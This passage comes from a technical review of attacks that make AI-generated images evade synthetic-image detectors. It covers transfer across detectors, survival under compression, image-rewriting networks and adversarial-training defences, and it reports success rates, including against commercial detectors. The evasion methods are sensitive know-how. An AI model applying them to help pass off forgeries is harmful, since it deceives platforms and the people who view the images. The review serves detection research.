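Some forgeries only need to look realistic, but others must also preserve a particular appearance. An invented candidate can have any hair colour, but a fake picture of a known person must keep the face recognisable, so a shift in skin tone could reveal the fake. Generator-side attacks can change images more freely partly because they don't guarantee that the picture stays the same.

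### What the quality measures can show

Seven measures appear often in this research, and each addresses only part of the problem.

| Measure | What it calculates | What it compares the image with | Goal it relates to |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Average squared difference between colour values, on a logarithmic scale | The original image | Same picture |
| SSIM | Similarity of brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | The original image | Same picture |
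| LPIPS | Distance between neural-network features, weighted to match human judgements of similarity | The original image | Same picture |
| FID | Difference between two sets of images in the average and spread of their features | A large set of photographs | Looking real |
| KID | Difference between the same kind of features, using the maximum mean discrepancy | A set of photographs | Looking real |
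| BRISQUE | Departure of local pixel statistics from those of undistorted photographs | No other image | Looking real |
| CLIP score | Match between CLIP's features for the image and for the text | The prompt | Intended meaning |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the simplest. For colour values from 0 to 255,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared difference. Changing every value by 8 gives about 30 decibels, whether the change is a slight overall brightening or a layer of speckle. SSIM and LPIPS distinguish between those two cases better, but they also require an original.

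An attack that generates its image from scratch has no original to compare it with, although researchers can create a substitute by running the generator without the attack, as Du and colleagues did. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS then measure how much the attack changed the picture, but not whether the result looks real. A convincing face with different hair would score badly on all three.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, avoids this by comparing whole collections. It passes both sets through an image-recognition network, summarises the features of each by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

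$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

with $r$ for the real images and $g$ for the generated ones. KID, the kernel inception distance, doesn't summarise the features this way and gives steadier results on small sets. Both suit attacks without an original, but neither can assess a single image, and a few badly deformed pictures may hardly affect the score.

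Dehdashtian and colleagues compared 50,000 steered and 50,000 unsteered images from FLUX-schnell with the same number of photographs. Steering changed the FID from 17.65 to 17.23, so the steered images, as a set, were no further from the photographs than the unsteered ones. With FLUX-dev, CLIP scores stayed within 0.2 points of those for unsteered images. Both tests used versions of FLUX, but steering made the most difference to Stable Diffusion 3.5.

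BRISQUE and the CLIP score are convenient here because they can assess an image without comparing it with an original. BRISQUE responds to noise, blur and similar distortion, so a cleanly rendered face with three eyes could score well. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that optimising the starting noise raised the average CLIP score from 28.05 to 28.18 across 6,000 pairs of images, so the pictures still matched their prompts. But the score can miss changes the prompt doesn't cover, since a cat in a new pose against a new background matches "photo of a cat" as well as the old one did.

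### What human judges saw

Automatic measures of realism can differ greatly from people's judgements. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate unaltered and altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The altered images came from six attacks with no limit on pixel changes. Three recoloured photographs and three used diffusion models. All six targeted a classifier that recognises objects, not a detector of AI-generated images. The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the rating for real photographs.

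None of the six attacks came close to real photographs, which the same participants rated 0.59 on average. The most convincing, a diffusion-based attack called AdvPP, averaged −0.52 and fooled the classifier only 8% of the time. Another diffusion-based attack, ACA, moves a photograph along a low-dimensional manifold in the diffusion model's latent space, much as in the sheet-of-paper analogy. Its images averaged −1.16 and often showed an abstract version of the main object with little background detail. Searching along a generator's manifold therefore doesn't guarantee a plausible picture.

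Fazlija and colleagues then compared these ratings with automatic measures. A Fréchet distance similar to FID gave its best score to the recolouring attack that people found least convincing, and its worst to AdvPP. A kernel distance similar to KID did better at the top of the ranking, where its first two attacks were the two that people rated most real. Among 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, even the most consistent rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

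The study probably understates how convincing generator-made evasive images can be. Its classifier had been trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks had to make larger changes, whereas Zhou and colleagues' detectors often failed after about ten small steps. The participants also knew that some images had been modified and had just seen examples, unlike someone scrolling past a profile picture.

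*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) reports a more favourable result. It surveyed 87 people, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, who found images from its diffusion-based attack harder to tell from real ones than images from ordinary PGD. This shows an improvement over pixel noise, which is easier to achieve than passing for a photograph.

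For images made to evade AI-image detectors in particular, there is little evidence from human viewers about realism. Li and colleagues' survey asked only which altered face looked most like the original, so it measured similarity rather than realism. The evidence that TIGA's faces look realistic consists of BRISQUE scores and example images, while the evidence for PolyJuice's images is mainly FID and CLIP-based scores. A direct test would mix evasive images with photographs and unattacked images from the same generator, then ask people which ones are real.

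## Which attacks carry over to unseen detectors and survive compression?

An attack that works perfectly on a known detector and an untouched file can still fail on a platform. A forger who can't query the platform's detector has to build the attack against a surrogate detector, and it may not transfer. The platform may also shrink and compress the uploaded image before running the detector, which can erase a small perturbation.

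### Why attacks transfer

Transfer depends on how far two detectors agree about which pixel changes matter. Let $s_i$ be the sensitivity of the surrogate's score to colour value $i$, and $g_i$ the sensitivity of the target's score. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ against the surrogate's gradient changes the target's score by about

$$-\epsilon \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i).$$

If all the $g_i$ have the same size and a share $p$ of the signs agree, this is $2p-1$ times the change a white-box attack would achieve. At 52% agreement, the attack keeps 4% of its effect. But a white-box attack on a 224-by-224 image moves the score about 388 times as far as typical random noise, so 4% of that is still about 15 times the effect of noise. A slight resemblance between detectors can therefore be enough for an attack to carry over. At 50% agreement, which two unrelated detectors would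 reach by chance, the terms cancel and the attack does no better than noise.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured which similarities between detectors help an attack carry over from one to another. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated and synthetic faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. They altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector, limiting the changes to 8/255, and tested the results on the other 59.

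AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, carried over best when the unseen detector had exactly the same network design as the detector used to craft the attack. Sharing the design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, other things being equal. A second attack optimises the perturbation over randomly rotated, shifted and resized copies of the image. Its success depended more on shared pretraining (21 points) and shared training data (19 points) than on shared design.

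With a randomly chosen surrogate, AutoAttack succeeded 7% of the time on average and the other attack 20%. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many fakes had at least one version that passed, using only surrogates that had a different network design from the target's and had not been trained on all of the target's training fakes. By this measure, the success rate was 64%. They tried 60 or 80 versions of every fake on each target, so an attacker who can upload only one version and can't tell which will pass would do much worse. Someone who can keep uploading until a version passes could come close to 64%.

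### The gap between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors

In 2024, attacks appeared to transfer much less well to a different family of detector. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, trained four convolutional and four CLIP-based detectors on the same images and attacked each one. With full access to the detector, the three attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image always succeeded. Attacks built on one family and tested on the other succeeded less than 46% of the time at the weaker of two strengths, and less than 64% at the stronger.

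To find out why, De Rosa and colleagues examined the frequencies in the perturbations. Those that fooled convolutional detectors consisted mostly of medium and high frequencies, which carry fine detail, while those that fooled CLIP-based detectors were concentrated at medium and low frequencies. The researchers then removed the high frequencies from test images. A CLIP-based detector reached its best performance with a fairly narrow band of low frequencies, but a comparable convolutional detector needed a band 50% wider. A perturbation made of fine detail therefore changes little that a CLIP-based detector uses.

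Whether an attack carries over to another detector can depend more on the frequencies the detector uses than on the network it is built on. Attacks transferred easily among three of the four convolutional detectors, even though one had a different backbone from the other two. They rarely worked on the fourth, which shared a backbone with two of the three but loses much of the fine detail because it shrinks the image in its first layer.

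Attacks built on CLIP-based detectors could make convolutional detectors accept fakes as real, which helps forgers. Attacks built on convolutional detectors mainly made CLIP-based detectors label photographs as fake, and only when the perturbation was strong enough to distort the picture visibly.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

De Rosa and colleagues used one surrogate at a time. An attacker with several can look for a perturbation that lowers all their scores together, which makes it less likely to exploit a quirk of just one. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, used this approach to build a public test set. They started with 4,800 photographs and 19,200 images from four text-to-image generators, and altered each at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, for a total of 72,000 images. Each perturbation minimises the average loss of seven detectors:

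$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the label the attacker wants and $\mathcal{L}$ is large when detector $f_m$ gives a different one.

Four of the seven detectors were described earlier or are close variants of ones that were: UnivCLIP, RINE, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues' convolutional detector, and a variant of it by Corvi and colleagues that keeps more fine detail. Two others were trained with DRCT, which pairs photographs with copies reconstructed by a diffusion model. One is built on CLIP and the other on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The last, LaDeDa, scores patches of 9 by 9 pixels and averages the scores.

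Eddoubi and colleagues tested transfer by leaving out one detector at a time and attacking the other six at 16/255. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged images that are synthetic. It ranges from 0 for a detector that catches no fakes to 1 for a perfect detector.

| Target | No attack | Best single surrogate | Other six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
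| Corvi and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| UnivCLIP | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| DRCT on ConvNeXt | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| DRCT on CLIP | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| RINE | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| LaDeDa | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The attack built on six detectors beat the one built on the best single surrogate on only two of the seven targets. Wang's and Corvi's detectors have nearly the same design and training images, so an attack on either one alone almost disabled the other. Adding five less similar surrogates made the attack weaker, presumably because the perturbation had to fool all six within the same budget. But an attacker who can't see the target doesn't know which surrogate is best, and using all six avoids the risk of picking one that achieves nothing. For instance, an attack built on Wang's detector alone left RINE's F1 at 0.84.

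LaDeDa's F1 rose under the six-detector attack, but its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.43. It had probably started labelling more images as fake, both real and generated.

Eddoubi and colleagues then tested the finished set on four detectors that they had not used to build it. At 16/255, the detectors' accuracy fell from 82–92% to 53–72%. Accuracy is a generous measure here, because four-fifths of the images are synthetic and a program that labelled everything fake would score 80%.

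Eddoubi and colleagues also tested their attack on commercial detectors. Sightengine rated a synthetic picture that had affected the stock market as fake with 70% confidence. After they added noise computed on Corvi's detector, Sightengine rated the picture as real with 91% confidence. In a small test with 50 synthetic images, Sightengine caught 66% before the attack and none after it, while the detection rate of its competitor Hive fell from 60% to 44%. The researchers saved the images as PNGs and didn't design the noise to survive processing.

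Larger sets of surrogates have since produced higher success rates. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a pixel attack built for a competition using 12 known detectors. Between 89% and 100% of its images passed five groups of detectors the attackers had no access to. JPEG compression and similar edits had fooled detectors that rely on frequency, but not those built on CLIP and similar features. Fooling the latter required a gradient-based attack.

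### What compression and resizing undo

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, tested whether transferred attacks survive the kind of processing social networks apply. Their medium setting, which they consider typical, shrinks an image to 75% of its size and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50 out of 100. Their high setting, which represents repeated sharing or aggressive compression, blurs the image, halves its size, saves it at quality 20 and adds noise.

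The experiment used four detectors (UnivCLIP, Corvi's detector and the two DRCT detectors) and 1,500 images, half of them photographs. All the attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the average AUC across the four detectors.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| PGD on one surrogate | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| PGD on three surrogates | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
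| Three surrogates, with random resizing | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| One perturbation shared by all images | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Query attack, up to 500 queries | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Mavali and colleagues give different averages for some of these attacks in their text, such as 0.37 instead of 0.08 for the shared perturbation, but the order of the attacks is the same.

The attack with random resizing lasted best because it prepares for processing in advance. At each step, it computes the gradient on a randomly transformed copy, so in effect it solves

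$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[f\big(r(x+\delta)\big)\big],$$

where $r$ is a random transformation such as resizing. A perturbation that works only when every pixel stays in place does badly on this average, so the search favours coarser and sturdier patterns. The cost is a more visible change. Its images had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for PGD on three surrogates.

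An attack could transfer well from one detector to another but poorly in the opposite direction. PGD built on Corvi's detector cut the AUC of DRCT on ConvNeXt from 0.86 to 0.01. The same attack built on DRCT cut the AUC of Corvi's detector only from 0.85 to 0.76, although both detectors are convolutional.

These AUC figures overstate the danger from forgers because Mavali and colleagues also altered the real photographs to make them look fake. A forger would alter only the fakes, so the photographs' scores would not change.

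The same problem affects their test on Hive. The test used 200 images and the attack with random resizing, this time built on all four detectors, and Hive's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.77. On the half of the images that came from Chameleon, a collection of fakes people had mistaken for photographs, a larger budget made evasion less successful. Hive caught 72% of those fakes at a budget of 4/255 and 82% at 8/255. Over the same range, the share of photographs it labelled correctly fell from 82% to 69%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong noise can itself resemble a trace of generation, so a stronger attack may make a fake easier to detect.

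Demchenko and colleagues report that their attacks on the reconstruction error still substantially reduced detection after realistic degradation of the images.

### Steered images on unseen detectors

Du and colleagues' test of TIGA, which steers the latent during generation, comes closest to a matched comparison with pixel attacks. They gave every attack the same starting noise, text description and map of facial features. The pixel attacks altered the face that the generator produced from these inputs without steering. They then tested all the resulting faces on detectors that no attack had used as a target or surrogate. For three of these detectors, the table gives the percentage of faces that passed. In each cell, the left number is for attacks aimed at DeiT, a vision transformer, and the right number is for attacks aimed at EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

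| Attack | UnivCLIP | Effort | PGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 22.1 | 4.3 |
| Single gradient step | 35.1 / 35.1 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 7.9 / 7.9 |
| PGD | 5.6 / 5.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| BruSLe (queries) | 33.6 / 31.7 | 56.9 / 54.1 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| R²BA (queries) | 20.9 / 18.1 | 15.9 / 11.4 | 9.3 / 12.6 |
| TIGA | 68.4 / 47.2 | 86.3 / 67.0 | 49.1 / 22.2 |

TIGA did best in every column. Several pixel attacks did worse than no attack. PGD got no faces past Effort, although 22% passed unaltered. BruSLe more than doubled the pass rate on Effort, even though Du and colleagues describe the pixel attacks as staying close to the unattacked rate on these detectors.

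As in the tests on known detectors, TIGA and the query attacks had the same number of queries, but only TIGA combined queries with surrogates. TIGA also had no limit on how much it could change each pixel, while the pixel attacks had to stay within 16/255.

The test sets also seem to have differed in size. TIGA's percentages in the table all match whole numbers of images out of 212. They can't come from a set of 700, the size that fits the results for the unattacked faces and nearly all of those for the pixel attacks. With 212 images, chance could shift TIGA's figures by up to about seven percentage points in either direction, too little to close most of the gaps.

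TIGA's own results depended heavily on which detector it targeted. PGC classified as real 49% of the faces aimed at DeiT but only 22% of those aimed at EfficientNet. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to the surrogates, which included EfficientNet when DeiT was the target and DeiT when EfficientNet was. But the queried detector also changed, so the test can't show which change was responsible.

TIGA's images also survived compression well. After JPEG compression at quality 50, between 92% and 99.9% of them still passed as real, depending on which of the four target detectors was used. The pass rate for PGD's images ranged from 31% to 99.9%. For SimBA, a query attack that was moderately successful before compression, the rate fell to between 1% and 19%.

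In Du and colleagues' tests, TIGA's images still passed as real after compression, but so did between 86% and 99.9% of the images from the single-step attack. The results therefore don't quite support their conclusion that only TIGA's evasiveness survives moderate processing. TIGA's advantage is that its images look clean, whereas the single-step images had heavy visible noise.

They don't report how many unattacked faces pass after processing, which makes results at the harshest settings hard to interpret. At JPEG quality 10, even SimBA's images passed one detector 86% of the time, probably mostly because of the compression. SimBA's low rates at quality 50 suggest that TIGA's success there came from the attack rather than the compression.

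*Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, the summary of a 2025 competition, reports that attacks on latents also outperformed pixel-level methods there, and that using several surrogates improved transfer. The winning team, which worked backwards from an image to a diffusion model's latent, scored 2,740, only slightly ahead of the runner-up, which combined gradients from several detectors and scored 2,709.

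### A network that rewrites finished images

Most pixel attacks run a new search for every image, but an attacker can instead train a network once to alter any fake so that it evades detectors. Adversarial Reality (2025) did this with a U-Net, a network that compresses an image in stages and then rebuilds it, using direct connections between the two halves to preserve fine detail. It fooled known detectors about 82% of the time on average. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) found the method's description too incomplete to reproduce. They also note that it was tested mostly on convolutional detectors, so the results give little evidence of transfer to other families.

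Their own version, Tricker, adds attention layers, which relate distant parts of the picture, and has about 8 million parameters. They train the network $T$ against a surrogate whose weights stay fixed, by minimising

$$-\alpha \log p_{\text{real}}\big(T(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{RMSE}\big(x,\,T(x)\big).$$

The first term falls as the surrogate becomes more confident that the rewritten image is real. RMSE is the root mean square difference between the rewritten image and the original, so the second term keeps the two close. The success rate was about 82% with a large $\beta$ and reached nearly 99% with a smaller one.

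Tricker is an input perturbation, despite the word "generative" in the paper's title. It changes a finished image from any source and does not alter the generator. It penalises large changes but has no strict perturbation budget.

Awad and colleagues trained a separate Tricker for each pairing of four detectors with five generators, using 4,000 images each time. Of the detectors, RINE and D³ use CLIP features, Gram-Net is a convolutional detector that measures texture, and SPAI uses a vision transformer to model the frequency spectrum of real images.

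They compared Tricker with two pixel attacks designed for transfer, MIG and MuMoDIG, at a budget of 16/255. MIG follows integrated gradients, which average a detector's gradients along a path towards the image instead of taking only the gradient at the image. This average is meant to vary less from one network design to another. MuMoDIG refines the choice of path. The table gives average recall, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. JPEG compression is at quality 75, and the last column is calculated from the results for individual detectors.

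| Attack | Known detector | Other detectors | Known detector, after JPEG | Other detectors, after JPEG | Same, without Gram-Net as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 90.4 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 73.3 |
| Tricker | 0.7 | 68.0 | 32.2 | 54.8 | 72.8 |
| MIG | 1.6 | 45.8 | 0.5 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| MuMoDIG | 0.4 | 51.1 | 2.8 | 45.8 | 61.0 |

Tricker, MIG and MuMoDIG all defeated a known detector almost completely, and plain PGD was close behind at 2.9%. Against other detectors, the pixel attacks did clearly better than Tricker. Tricker usually changed the image less, with an average LPIPS distance from the original of 0.04, compared with 0.19 for MIG and 0.15 for MuMoDIG. Against Gram-Net, the pixel attacks changed the image less, because very small pixel changes were enough to fool it. In its worst cases, Tricker left ring-shaped marks, while the pixel attacks spread noise across the picture.

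JPEG compression alone cut average recall from 90.4% to 55.1%. About two-thirds of that drop came from Gram-Net, whose recall fell from 93.5% to 0.5%, while SPAI's recall hardly changed. Any attack on Gram-Net looks successful after compression, so the last column better shows what the attacks add. By that measure, Tricker lowers recall by half a percentage point and the two pixel attacks lower it by about 12 points. Average recall on compressed images was almost the same with Tricker (54.8%) as without any attack (55.1%), though Awad and colleagues cite the fall from 68.0% to 54.8% as evidence that compression improves Tricker's transfer.

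Compression also explains only part of the rise in a known detector's recall against Tricker, from 0.7% to 32.2%. The 0.7% comes from images made by the generator Tricker had trained on, while the 32.2% also includes images from four unfamiliar generators per model. Tricker usually works on images from a new generator, but not always. Versions trained to fool D³ on the other four generators still left D³ with 43% recall on images from BigGAN, an older GAN.

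How well an attack carries over depends heavily on the pair of detectors, which the averages don't show. Trickers trained against RINE cut Gram-Net's recall to 6% on images from unfamiliar generators, but those trained against Gram-Net had no apparent effect on RINE, whose recall stayed at 96%. MIG showed a similar pattern on images enlarged to twice their size, a change that alone has almost no effect on the detectors. Attacks built on either of the CLIP-based detectors, RINE and D³, reduced the other's recall to between 1% and 7%, and Gram-Net's to less than 1%. The CLIP-based detectors still caught more than three-quarters of the fakes when attacks were built on Gram-Net.

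This qualifies the gap that De Rosa and colleagues found between detector families. Attacks transfer better between detectors that share CLIP features, as expected, but attacks built on CLIP-based detectors also defeated a convolutional one. Attacks built for many other detectors also fool a fragile one such as Gram-Net. Attacks built on Gram-Net transfer poorly, probably because the small changes that fool it don't affect anything sturdier detectors rely on.

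Tricker's main advantage is speed. Once trained, it rewrites an image in about 13 milliseconds. MIG takes between 0.4 and 16 seconds, depending on how long the detector's gradients take to compute. Training takes just under two and a half hours on average, so Tricker saves time only after

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{pixel}} - t_{\text{Tricker}}} \right\rceil$$

images, where $t_{\text{pixel}}$ and $t_{\text{Tricker}}$ are the times per image. Compared with MIG, this break-even point is 608 images for D³ and 7,956 for Gram-Net. Compared with MuMoDIG, it ranges from 1,730 to 5,954. The calculation treats every rewritten image as equally useful, which holds only if the attacker knows the target. A forger with one picture to place, or an unknown detector to get past, would do better with a pixel attack.

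### Why the results don't form one ranking

The studies disagree about which attacks are strong. Mavali and colleagues found their query attack the weakest of the five they tested, while two of the three general-purpose query attacks tested by Du and colleagues succeeded on at least 97% of images on average. The two studies used different algorithms, and Du and colleagues allowed twice as many queries and twice the pixel budget. They also counted fakes that were reclassified as real, whereas Mavali and colleagues measured AUC. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

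| Study | Images | Attacker's access | Limit on the change | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Four text-to-image generators, and photographs | Gradients of up to seven surrogates | 8/255 to 32/255 | F1, accuracy and AUC |
| Mavali and colleagues | Three collections of fakes, and photographs | Gradients of up to four surrogates, or 500 queries | 8/255 in the main tests | Mainly AUC, with photographs altered too |
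| Du and colleagues | Faces from one generator | 1,000 queries, gradients of one surrogate, or (TIGA only) queries and three surrogates | 16/255, or none for TIGA | Share of fakes that pass |
| Awad and colleagues | Five generators | Gradients of one surrogate | 16/255, or a penalty for Tricker | Recall at a fixed threshold |

Detectors with the same name can differ between studies. Mavali and colleagues trained UnivCLIP on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Eddoubi and colleagues trained it on millions of images from four generators. Du and colleagues tested a version trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ProGAN. Because training data affects how well attacks transfer, an attack's pass rate against one version may not hold for another.

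TIGA clearly beat PGD on unseen detectors, but PGD had a single surrogate and made no allowance for processing. In Mavali and colleagues' tests, using three surrogates and random resizing turned PGD from a mediocre transfer attack into one that defeated all four detectors, even after typical compression. None of the four studies compared TIGA with this stronger version of PGD on the same faces and detectors, though that comparison would matter most for choosing between steering and pixel attacks.

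## Does training detectors on adversarial images make them resistant?

In adversarial training, a defender reproduces an attack and adds the resulting images, correctly labelled, to the detector's training data. This has made some detectors much harder to fool with the attack they trained on, but left others no better than chance. Several studies also evaluate adversarial training by how well the detector recognises images from new generators, which is different from resisting an attack.

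### Training on the worst permitted image

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\phi(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the detector with weights $\phi$, $y$ is the correct label of image $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the detector's error. $S(x)$ is the set of images the attacker may substitute for $x$. The inner part finds the permitted image that the detector gets most wrong, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In practice, a program alternates between attacking the detector and training it on the resulting images. It repeats the attack after each update because images that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

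The choice of $S$ determines what the detector learns to resist. For input perturbations, $S(x)$ contains every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the detector learns to give the same label to images that differ by a few grey levels. That doesn't prepare it for a generated portrait with a new pose and different lighting. For generator-side manipulation, $S(x)$ contains other outputs of the generator for the same prompt, so the detector is trained on unusual outputs, but not on images whose fine traces an attacker has disturbed after generation.

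A pixel budget can also make the task impossible. Suppose a fake is a photograph $x$ plus a faint pattern $t$, and no value in the pattern exceeds $2\epsilon$. Adding half the pattern to the photograph gives the same image as removing half from the fake:

$$x + \tfrac{t}{2} = (x+t) - \tfrac{t}{2}.$$

Both changes are within the budget, so the detector would have to label this one image both real and fake. At a budget of 8/255, the problem affects any trace of 16 grey levels or less. The detector can succeed only if real and fake images also differ in some coarser way.

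### Pixel training works on some faces and collapses elsewhere

In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) applied pixel-based adversarial training to detectors of AI-generated faces. They used three collections of photographs (CelebA, LFW and Selfie) and two of synthetic faces (SFHQ and SDFace). For each batch, they used PGD to alter the images to fool the current detector, then trained it to minimise the sum of its errors on the original and altered images.

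Without adversarial training, a white-box attack cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from nearly 100% to 0% on all five collections. The table shows its percentage accuracy after adversarial training, with unaltered images on the left of each cell and attacked images on the right.

| Test collection | Trained on all five | Trained on LFW and SFHQ | Trained on CelebA and SDFace |
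|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 100.0 / 99.0 | 1.6 / 0.6 | 100.0 / 99.6 |
| LFW (photographs) | 99.9 / 89.0 | 92.7 / 64.1 | 96.0 / 21.2 |
| Selfie (photographs) | 99.7 / 97.2 | 11.1 / 6.4 | 92.0 / 48.1 |
| SFHQ (synthetic) | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.7 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| SDFace (synthetic) | 82.5 / 70.8 | 99.4 / 64.5 | 89.2 / 47.7 |

When trained on all five collections, the network resisted the attack well. The main drawback was that it now missed 17.5% of the SDFace fakes that had not been attacked. Training also took 15 hours instead of 3.3.

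Training on attacked images from only two collections can make a detector much less accurate on unaltered images from others. Sun and colleagues report that adversarial training on LFW and SFHQ raised a network's accuracy on attacked SDFace images from 0% to 64.5%. But the network also became much more likely to label any image fake, and the share of CelebA's unaltered photographs it mislabelled rose from 6% to 98%. The network trained on CelebA and SDFace made the opposite mistake, and its detection rate for unaltered SFHQ faces fell from 100% to 1.5%. A vision transformer showed milder versions of both problems.

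Sun and colleagues also combined adversarial training with DIRE, the reconstruction-based detector. After training on all five collections, this combination was at least 99.8% accurate on attacked images, but the attack was probably too weak to test it properly. In their published procedure, the gradient comes from the classifier's response to the altered image and doesn't pass through DIRE's reconstruction. In one case, the attack raised accuracy from 25.6% to 40.5%. Jiang and colleagues did follow the gradient through the reconstruction, and reduced ordinary DIRE's accuracy to nearly 0%. Demchenko and colleagues regard the weakness as inherent to detectors that rely on reconstruction error. Nobody in these studies tested an adversarially trained DIRE against an attack that follows the full gradient through the reconstruction.

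Outside faces, pixel training failed. On a collection based on ImageNet, whose photographs show many kinds of subject, Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 was 67.6% accurate with or without an attack. They report that it gave every image the same label. (Their ResNet figures for a second non-face collection match those for LFW faces in the table's last column digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.)

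Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, found the same collapse on a larger scale. They tried several versions of adversarial training on images from ProGAN and on GenImage, a collection from eight generators. For every detector they tested, accuracy stayed around 50% or lower on both clean and attacked images. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained to tell dogs from cats did not collapse, so the failure was specific to the task.

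They analysed the failure with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Z$ be the detector's features for an unaltered image, $\Delta Z$ the shift an attack causes in them, and $Y$ the correct label. The information that the attacked features carry about the label is approximately

$$I(Z+\Delta Z;\,Y) \approx I(Z;Y) + I(\Delta Z;\,Y \mid Z).$$

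The second term stayed low in both tasks. The first stayed near zero only for generated images, so the network had learned nothing useful even about unaltered ones. This describes the collapse precisely but doesn't explain it, since the features of any detector that guesses contain no information about the label.

One possible cause is that the traces of generation are faint. A change of a few grey levels can't erase the difference in shape between a dog and a cat, but many traces of generation may be small enough for the contradiction described above to arise. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations of the same size moved the features of generated-image detectors further than those of a dog-and-cat classifier.

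The same idea would explain the odd results on faces. Two collections of faces can differ in framing, lighting or background, and those differences survive a pixel attack. A detector that relies on them will look robust on its own collections but misjudge images from a third. Neither study tested this directly.

There are no results for FPBA, the frequency-based attack, against adversarially trained detectors. Diao and colleagues wanted to run that test, but the training didn't converge. They instead tested a milder defence, which raises the chance of blurring and JPEG-compressing each training image from 10% to 50%. Against a transformer detector trained this way, PGD's success rate fell from 99.3% to 87.3%, but FPBA's fell only from 100% to 99.2%. Diao also co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' paper, so the two papers' reports of failed training are not independent. Sun and colleagues, who reported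 the failure on non-face images, are a separate group.

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM that needs no retraining. They noticed that white-box attacks tend to make a detector extremely confident in its wrong answer, while query attacks leave it unusually unsure. TRIM therefore reverses the label of any image for which the detector's confidence falls outside a normal range. It then blurs, crops and flips the remaining images at random, and reverses the label if this greatly changes the detector's output. Zhang and colleagues report that TRIM outperformed the best existing defence by 33.88% on ProGAN and 28.91% on GenImage.

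They also designed adaptive attacks that keep the detector's confidence within the normal range, which is why TRIM has its second stage. Because TRIM reverses labels, an attacker who knows the rule could also try to make a fake look so obviously fake that TRIM changes the verdict to "real".

### OMAT: training on optimised starting noise

Training on a generator's own outputs avoids the contradiction in pixel training if those outputs still carry the generator's traces. Zhou and colleagues turned their attack, which optimises Stable Diffusion's starting noise, into a defence called On-Manifold Adversarial Training (OMAT). They suspected that detectors were learning patterns that depend on the starting noise instead of traces left by the denoising network and decoder. This was plausible because earlier research had shown that a classifier can identify the random seed behind a generated image.

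OMAT has three stages:

1. Train a detector on photographs and ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.
2. Keep the prompt and generator fixed, and optimise the starting noise until the detector labels the image real. Zhou and colleagues collected 6,000 such images, six for each of 1,000 prompts.
3. Label these images as fake, add them to the original training data and continue training the detector.

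OMAT runs its attack once, against the original detector, so it completes only one round of the min–max loop. Running the generator repeatedly for every training image would take far more computation than a pixel attack.

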